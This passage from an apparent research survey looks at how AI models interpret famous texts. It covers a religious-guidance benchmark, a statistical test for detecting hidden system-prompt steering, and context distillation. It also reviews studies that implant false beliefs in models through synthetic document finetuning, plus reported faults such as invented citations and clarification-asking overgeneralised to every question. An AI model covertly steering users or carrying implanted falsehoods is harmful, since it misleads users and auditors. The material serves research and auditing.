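> Most historical scholars read this as a sign to King Ahaz, in about 735 BC, that a young woman would soon bear a son. Many Christians, following Matthew, read it as a prophecy of the virgin birth of Jesus.

A harder objection follows from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' own argument about learning. If students benefit from working out what the green light means, giving them three readings could spare them that effort just as giving them one would. A tutor might do better to ask what they noticed about the light. The paper does mention a tutoring system that gives hints instead of solutions, and it suggests a control that lets users switch between a best guess and a set of alternatives.

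Both papers are conceptual, and neither tests whether readers who see two interpretations understand a text better or just keep the interpretation they started with.

### Applying the targets to different questions

Naming both readings suits some questions much better than others. The table gives a short default answer for each type.

| Type | Plain question | Possible default answer |
|---|---|---|
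| Settled error | Who wrote "The Road Less Traveled", the poem about two roads? | Robert Frost, but its title is "The Road Not Taken". |
| Majority view | Did Frost's traveller take the less worn road? | He says he will claim so, but most critics point out that he first describes the roads as about equally worn. |
| Live dispute | What does the irony in Frost's poem amount to? | Critics disagree. Frank Lentricchia concludes that the choices which shape a life are irrational. Mark Richardson thinks that even careless choices can turn out to be decisive. |

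When a popular version is known to be wrong, giving it equal space would mislead people. The answer can still mention it, because a user who has seen the wrong title many times may want to know that it is wrong. If most specialists hold one reading, the answer should say so, since "some say one thing and some another" hides how the specialists divide. When specialists are still disputing a reading, an answer that names only one critic favors that critic's side.

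Naming both readings also works well for "What does Isaiah 7:14 mean?", which could be a historian's question or a believer's. It answers either user and tells each about the other question. In an app that a Catholic parish runs for its members, the context already makes clear which question the user means, and the parish could reasonably instruct the model to begin with the Church's reading.

### Developers' published rules

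OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. An older version included a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes its core idea as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists the objectivity rule as a user-level rule, next to one about presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

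OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes objectivity as the default and says that users and developers can override most of the guidelines. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, explains why the company gives them this much control. If its models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own idea of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging morality at a very broad level. The parish's instruction therefore seems to be a change these rules allow.

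A rule about "significant viewpoints" appears to favour naming both readings in answer to a plain question about Isaiah. But someone has to decide which viewpoints are significant and which sources are reliable, and a historian and a bishop could reasonably draw up different lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make this point about a rubric that OpenAI proposed for measuring political bias, where a judging model has to decide what "legitimate viewpoints" means. They also cite a study in which several models applied Anthropic's constitutional rules to the same scenarios and disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of them.

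Published rules describe what a developer wants, which may differ from what its models do. *Claude's constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" and announce a set of tests that measure how well models follow it. An equivalent test for famous texts would ask plain questions about them and count how often the answers name the significant readings.

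### Instructions tested on religious questions

A benchmark of religious guidance, FMG-Bench, shows how much instructions can change default answers. Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, put its 120 scenarios to 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and collected 8,792 scored responses. The scenarios cover primary doctrine such as the Trinity, secondary doctrine such as infant baptism, tertiary doctrine such as the details of the end times, and pastoral situations such as grief or abuse. Each model answered under four conditions:

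- *Raw* gave the model no guidance from the benchmark.
- *Guided* told it to reason openly, cite only what it could support, respect the user's freedom to decide, and recommend human help in cases of danger or severe distress.
- *Preference* added a religious tradition for the model to take into account.
- *Comparison* also asked it to bring out meaningful disagreements among faithful Christians.

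Three other models scored every response out of 100, and Chao averaged their scores. The table shows the average for raw answers and how much each other condition raised it.

| | Raw score | Guided | Preference | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastoral situations | 85.7 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +2.9 |
| Primary doctrine | 84.5 | +3.5 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| Secondary doctrine | 88.7 | +2.6 | +3.1 | +2.2 |
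| Tertiary doctrine | 90.1 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| **All scenarios** | 87.2 | +4.0 | +3.7 | +1.8 |

The guided instructions raised the average score by 3.96 points. Every model improved, by between 2.1 points (GPT-5.4) and 5.8 points (Llama 4 Maverick). The biggest gain was in recommending outside help when someone needed it, where the average rose from 85.9 to 96.7, but this has little to do with interpreting texts.

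The answers' stability also rose from 92.88 to 98.02. Chao measured this by rewording the questions, adding social pressure or slipping in false premises, and checking how much the answers' scores changed. A model could still switch readings between two wordings without lowering its stability if both answers earned similar scores.

The comparison condition, which is the closest to an instruction to name several readings, did worse than the guided condition at every level. On primary doctrine, it hardly improved on the raw answers. It scored lower even on representing disagreement fairly, averaging 90.5 compared with 91.1 for the guided condition.

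The rubric probably explains part of this. Chao describes the benchmark as Protestant-designed, although it adapts its criteria for questions asked from a Catholic or Orthodox position. On primary doctrine, a good answer must treat the creeds as boundaries of Christian belief, and an answer that denies creedal orthodoxy can't score above 49. A historian who explained the Trinity as a doctrine that took shape through centuries of dispute might lose marks for making it sound like one interpretation among several. Chao lists this fault, relativising primary doctrine, among those that spike in the comparison condition, but the judges flagged it less often there (43 times) than in raw answers (54 times).

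Comparison also has problems that don't depend on anyone's theology. The judges flagged invented claims about sources in 54 of the 2,198 comparison answers, more than any other fault in that condition. Weaker models' scores also fell the most. Compared with the preference condition, asking for disagreements lowered the average score of ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite by 8.5 points, but changed the averages of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 by less than 0.1. A developer with a strong model may therefore be able to ask for several readings without lowering its score much.

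Human reviewers have not yet checked the scores. As a preliminary check, Chao had GPT-5.4 play reviewers from five Christian traditions. These simulated reviewers scored raw answers 6.5 points lower than the judges did, guided answers 9.0 points lower and comparison answers 12.3 points lower. Applying those differences to the averages would cut the guided gain from 4.0 points to about 1.5 and put comparison almost 4 points below raw. This adjustment is rough, because the simulated reviewers covered only 30 scenarios and a model playing a Baptist may not score answers the way a Baptist would. Chao thinks the improvement is probably real but somewhat smaller than the headline figure.

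None of the benchmark's scoring criteria measures whether an answer gives a reading that specialists hold, so the results show that instructions can change defaults but not that they produce scholarly readings. A direct test could use a system prompt such as "When a text has more than one established reading, name each briefly and say who holds it." Researchers would ask plain questions about Isaiah and Frost, as well as about settled errors and control texts such as *Animal Farm*. A good instruction would make the model mention both readings of Isaiah without making it defend a false title or invent a rival reading of *Animal Farm*.

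### Detecting a hidden instruction

A system prompt can make a model name both readings, but it can also make the model favour one, and users usually can't see the prompt. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) shows how hard the prompt's influence can be to notice from the answer alone. With a neutral prompt, a model's answer about abortion lists points of agreement and dispute. When the prompt describes the model as a member of a conservative Christian community and tells it never to mention its faith, the answer stresses protecting the vulnerable and supporting mothers.

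Kröger and Barkett tested whether an outsider could detect this kind of change from the answers alone. They adapted a method that Levin and colleagues had devised for checking whether two services use the same system prompt. It works as follows:

1. The auditor writes a few open questions about a topic. Kröger and Barkett used five per experiment.
2. The auditor puts each question to the model several times, and does the same again at a later date.
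3. A program turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the embeddings in each batch.
4. The program calculates how similar the two averages are. Call this *s*.
5. For each question, it then mixes the old and new answers, splits them at random into two new batches, and calculates the similarity of the new averages. It repeats this many times.

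The result is a p-value:

p = random splits with similarity no higher than *s* ÷ all random splits

If nothing has changed, the old and new answers are interchangeable, so *s* should look like the similarities from the random splits. If the model's answers have shifted, the two real batches will be less similar to each other than the two batches in almost any random split. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a change.

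Kröger and Barkett tested this by altering system prompts. One set gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4 a religious outlook, for example by telling them they were Bible-believing Christians. Another set gave them sympathy for a political controversy or conspiracy theory and told them to let it influence their answers without stating it. The auditing questions covered general matters such as economic inequality and schools, without mentioning the theory. In a final experiment, they rewrote Grok 4's long published prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview.

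Accuracy ranged from 95% to 100%. Across all the experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 altered prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 cases with an unchanged prompt.

A positive result shows only that the answers changed. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift, so someone still has to read the answers and judge whether the position they take has changed. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, not retraining or new search sources. If each monthly check has a 5% false-alarm rate, twelve independent checks have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

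An auditor could ask open questions about famous texts, such as Isaiah and Frost's poems, each month and read the answers whenever the test detected a change. But the test compares answers with earlier ones, so it would miss an instruction that had been there from the start, such as one that had made an app favour the evangelical reading of Isaiah since its launch.

Disclosure would help with that. Razeghi proposes that every system used for interpretation should have a written specification of its permitted sources, assumptions and values, which users can read, and a log of changes to it. The parish app could then state that it follows Catholic teaching. xAI already publishes Grok 4's system prompt. An auditor who can run the same model with a published prompt can use Levin and colleagues' original test to check whether the public service answers the same way.

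## Changing the default by training

An instruction in a system prompt affects only the conversations that include it. To change how a model answers a plain question without instructions, a developer has to train the model. Nobody seems to have tried this with readings of canonical texts, so the evidence comes from medical questions, safety rules, general traits and invented facts.

Two studies have trained models on canonical texts for the narrower task of finding related passages, without interpreting them. *Retrieving Biblical Intertextual References in Karen Blixen's Seven Gothic Tales* (2026) matches Blixen's allusions with their biblical sources. For her phrase "Behemoth og Leviatan", an untrained model ranked the first verse of the correct Job passage 430th, while the trained model ranked a verse from that passage first. *MiqraBERT* (2026) describes a model trained on just over a thousand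 pairs to detect parallel verses in Biblical Hebrew.

### Training a model on its own prompted answers

*Context distillation* trains a model to answer without a prompt as it already answers with one. For readings of texts, it could work like this:

1. Collect plain questions about many texts, such as "What does Isaiah 7:14 mean?"
2. Put each question to the model with an added request for what specialists hold.
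3. Discard answers that cite nonexistent articles, credit a critic with the wrong view, or present one side of a live dispute as settled.
4. Remove the request, and train the model to give the remaining answers to the plain questions alone.

Call the prompted model the teacher and the model in training the student. Training minimises the divergence between their answers:

divergence = Σ P_teacher(answer | question, prompt) × log [P_teacher(answer | question, prompt) ÷ P_student(answer | question)]

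The sum runs over possible answers and is zero when the two models give each answer with the same probability. Suppose every answer either gives the scholarly reading or doesn't, and the teacher gives it 80% of the time and the student 30%. The divergence is then about 0.53. It falls to 0.09 when the student reaches 60%, and to zero at 80%. So the method trains the student toward the elicited rate and no higher, unless the filter also removes answers that lack the scholarly reading.

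Askell and colleagues described context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). In the original method, the student learns from answers the teacher has already written, but in use it has to continue from its own words. If it opens with "The poem celebrates independence", it has not been trained to recover, because the teacher never wrote that opening.

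In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the student write its own answer without the prompt. The teacher, which has the prompt, then gives its probabilities for each next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Ye and colleagues also reverse the two models' places in the formula that compares these probabilities, which penalises the student for words to which the teacher gives a low probability. The older version pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, which they say can lead to invented claims when the student can't match the teacher.

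They tested the method on prompts that another team had optimised for medical and safety questions. The table shows accuracy on 500 medical questions.

| Model | No prompt | With prompt | Older distillation | New distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

Both distilled versions did better without the prompt than the original models did with it. Practice on medical training questions may explain some of this. In their maths and game experiments, Ye and colleagues also kept whichever saved version of the student scored best on the test questions, which inflates a score in the same way as reporting only the best of many prompts. The improvement over the unprompted models is probably too large for selection alone to explain.

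A developer who trains a model to read Frost differently would not want it to get worse at medicine. When a small Qwen model learned the safety prompt from a larger one, its medical accuracy stayed about the same under the new method and ended roughly 4 points higher than under the older method. On the medical task, a student scored 56.8% when its teacher was frozen and 50.0% when the teacher changed along with it.

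The newer method has a drawback for readings of texts because the teacher never writes a complete answer, which leaves step 3 with nothing to filter. If the teacher tends to invent critics, the student will learn to do so too. A developer would have to check the teacher's answers beforehand and drop the questions the teacher gets wrong.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a filtered version. The team gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a system prompt describing a desirable trait and had it answer invented requests for advice, then revise each answer in a separate conversation. They removed unrealistic answers and near-duplicate questions, then trained Gemini 3 Flash on the rest without the system prompt. Flash improved on all four safety tests, which were deliberately unlike the training data. In one, a simulated therapy client pressed it to endorse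 delusions. So the training also changed Flash's answers to kinds of questions it hadn't covered, as training a new default for texts would have to do.

### PRISM

Expert personas improve some answers and harm others, so distilling a persona's behaviour into every answer would also distil the harm. Hu and colleagues designed PRISM to keep only the improvements. It has five stages:

1. *Generating questions.* For each of twelve personas, the model writes questions that the persona should be good at.
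2. *Answering twice.* The model answers each question with the persona and without it.
3. *Comparing.* The same model judges the two answers side by side, then again with their order swapped. The persona's answer wins only if the model chooses it both times.
4. *Training a gate.* A small classifier learns to predict from the question alone whether the persona's answer will win.
5. *Training an adapter.* A small set of added weights learns to produce the winning answers without the persona, by minimising a divergence as in context distillation.

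In use, the gate scores each question from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or above switches on the adapter; otherwise, the original model answers. The table shows each model's average over 15 categories, covering open-ended tasks, multiple-choice knowledge and refusal of harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Expert persona | Adapter always on | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 73.5 |
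| Mistral-7B | 79.9 | 71.4 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 49.1 | 49.6 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 50.5 | 44.9 | 48.5 | 50.6 |

With the adapter always on, Qwen's accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 71.7% to 67.4%. It stayed at 71.7% with the gate, because the gate used the adapter for only about 6% of those questions, compared with 73% to 78% of the safety questions. For the two reasoning models (the last two rows), the gate sent at least 97% of all questions to the original model, so PRISM hardly changed their scores.

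There is no sign that PRISM improved answers about the humanities. Qwen's score on the ten open-ended humanities questions rose from 8.40 to 8.60 out of 10, well within the margin of error, and its score on multiple-choice humanities questions did not change.

PRISM would need changes before it could teach scholarly readings. A model asked for questions that suit a professor of Hebrew Bible may write them in a professor's vocabulary, but the training needs questions in plain language. The judging stage is a bigger problem, because a model that has only listed the readings of Isaiah 7:14 has no basis for choosing the historical one and may pick whichever answer sounds more learned.

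Hu and colleagues found a fault of this kind themselves. When Mistral scored answers one at a time, it gave the maths persona's answer the higher score in 68 of 100 comparisons, although a separate judge found that the persona lowered its maths score from 9.05 to 6.10. Mistral was rewarding longer answers with more steps. The researchers switched to comparing answers side by side in both orders. Swapping the order cancels a bias towards the first answer, but a judge biased towards length could still choose the longer answer both times. For questions about texts, it would be safer to have scholars list what a good answer must contain and to judge both answers against that list.

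The gate may also be too simple, because it uses the question's representation after only the model's first layer. That is probably enough to recognise a multiple-choice question by its format, but perhaps not to detect that critics reject the popular reading of "The Road Not Taken" and accept the popular one of *Animal Farm*.

### Raters who know the texts

Ordinary raters may reward an interpretation because it is familiar, so a developer could have specialists rate the answers instead. The specialists can only reward a reading that appears in the answers they see. If the model gives the scholarly reading in 30% of its default answers, 42% of random pairs will contain one answer with it and one without. If it gives the reading in 1% of answers, only about 2% of pairs will, and the specialists will spend most of their time comparing versions of the popular reading.

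The remedy is to produce one answer of each pair with a prompt and the other without. Google DeepMind did this, using a system prompt and treating the prompted answer as the preferred one. A standard form of preference training mostly made the rejected answers less likely, without making the preferred ones more likely. Applied to Frost, this could produce a model that avoids the popular reading but is no more likely to give the scholarly one. A modified version sometimes did slightly better than training on the preferred answers alone, but it was harder to keep stable, and the team concluded that it wasn't worth using.

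Specialists can also explain what is wrong with an answer. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that a preference for one essay over another gives a model little information about whether the fault lay in the evidence, an assumption about context or an inference. An essay on Isaiah 7:14 might explain *'almah* correctly and then claim that no Christian scholar accepts the historical reading. A low rating for the essay would penalize the correct explanation along with the false claim. Comments on individual claims would avoid this but would take experts much longer. Hershcovich and colleagues propose comparing the two kinds of feedback on works kept out of training, to find out whether the extra work leads to better interpretation. They also want the training data to include several defensible readings of a text, with comments on the strengths and weaknesses of each.

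### Documents that state the scholarly reading

A developer can also use *synthetic document finetuning*. One language model generates thousands of articles, textbook passages and news reports that treat a claim as true, and the developer trains another model on them, much as it was first trained on web text. Most research on this method has used false claims, because a model that accepts one must have learned it from the documents.

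Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold such claims. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on 40,000 documents for each fact and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then checked whether the model used the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it stood by the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements.

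Models trained on documents containing false facts used most of those facts in related tasks and defended them through four rounds of argument with another model. Models given a false fact only in a system prompt also used it, but often gave it up when challenged. This suggests that a model challenged by a sceptical user would be more likely to keep a reading it learned in training than one supplied by a system prompt.

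Training implanted claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A trained probe could also distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible falsehoods.

The scholarly reading of a famous text should be easier to teach than a falsehood, since it is usually in the model's training data already. But Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts, and they note that many uses would require implanting connected systems of beliefs or beliefs about values. An interpretation of Frost is closer to such beliefs than to an isolated fact like an oven temperature. Their results also suggest a risk that training on documents that present Lentricchia's bleak conclusion as settled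 might make a model defend it just as firmly.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single small model on documents about many facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a tag, so that the model would believe any new fact placed in the tag. On some tests it came close to models that were each trained on thousands of documents about one fact. When users pushed back, the models trained on one fact kept to it more often, which confirms the advantage of training on documents about the fact itself. However, those models also lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. A developer training a model on literature would want to check for that.

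Teaching a model a fact may not change its default answers. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports that models often recalled a taught fact when asked directly but did not use it in other tasks where it mattered. Google DeepMind likewise found that its first document-trained models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Both findings closely resemble the gap between elicited and default answers. A model that already reports the critics' view of Frost when asked could be trained on many more essays about the poem and still open with the popular reading.

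Højmark and Scheurer's fixes were to make the documents more like the test tasks and, in some cases, to put the test prompts at the start of the documents. For Frost, the documents could show people asking what the poem means and getting the critics' answer. But putting test prompts in the documents made some models write less like assistants. More generally, training on documents caused models to trail off into gibberish after finishing an answer, which happened in 2% to 10% of one model's responses.

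How the documents word the reading also matters. A model trained on the statement "the sign was meant for Ahaz" learns the historian's answer as the truth, and may give it to a believer who asked a different question. If the documents instead say "most historical scholars think the sign was meant for Ahaz", the model learns that scholars hold this view, which it may already know.

### Learning to sound contrarian

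If critics reject the popular reading of every text in the training questions, many of the answers will open with something like "Contrary to popular belief". This opening is the easiest part to learn because it recurs while the readings change from text to text. The model could then use it for *Animal Farm*, whose popular reading critics largely accept, and invent a different reading to follow it.

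Google DeepMind ran into the same problem when it trained its model to ask for clarification of unclear requests. Each training example was reasonable, but the model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" According to the team, a model given too many examples of "if X then Y" may learn "always do Y".

Text written by models makes this more likely because it is repetitive. Højmark and Scheurer found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in their synthetic documents. Google DeepMind had a model look for repeated patterns in batches of training conversations and then count how often each occurred in a larger sample. One pattern was an opening sentence that directly agreed with or rejected the user's premise. Removing the examples that contained it cut its rate in the trained model's answers only from 52% to 41%.

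For texts, training data would probably help more if it included many questions where the popular reading is right, with answers that simply give that reading. The model would then have to learn when specialists disagree with the public, because always opening with a correction would be wrong half the time. Answers that state the scholarly reading directly, without announcing that it will surprise anyone, would also give the model less of a formula to copy.

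### Testing the new default

A test of the new default should use texts that were not in the training data. If a model is trained on some questions about "The Road Not Taken" and tested on others, it could repeat one memorised reading in answer to all of them. The test for a model trained on poems should also include plays and scripture. If the model improves only on poems, it has probably learned something about how people discuss poems.

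In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model in two ways. The developer then asks each version 100 plain questions about new texts whose popular reading specialists reject, and 100 control questions to check whether it has merely learned to disagree.

| | Before training | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the scholarly reading | 30 | 70 | 65 |
| Invents a departure on control questions | 5 | 35 | 8 |
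| Net gain | | 10 | 32 |

The net gain is the rise in the first row minus the rise in the second. Version A gives the scholarly reading more often, but it has mostly learned to contradict popular readings. Version B interprets texts better, although a developer who looked only at the first row would choose A.

Questions that specialists still dispute need a separate count of how many answers include at least two positions and attribute each to the people who hold it. A model trained to give "the specialists' view" may present one critic's position as the view of all specialists, and a marker looking for that critic's position would give it a higher score.

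The last test measures whether the model keeps its answer when the user objects. In Sutradhar and Roger's version, the user first asks the model whether it is sure and says reliable sources disagree. The user then claims to have checked authoritative references and tells the model to correct itself. The model passes only if it states the fact at the start and maintains it after both objections.

That procedure rewards a model for sticking to its answer, which suits a study of implanted beliefs but not a test of interpretation. Hershcovich and colleagues want a model to keep a well-supported reading when someone merely challenges it, and to revise a weak one when the criticism is good. To test for this, a researcher could object to the equal-roads reading without giving a reason in one conversation, and in another supply a version of the poem altered so that one road really is less worn. The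 model should change its answer only in the second. It should also change its answer about Isaiah 7:14 if the user replies, "I meant, what does the Church teach?", because that is a different question.
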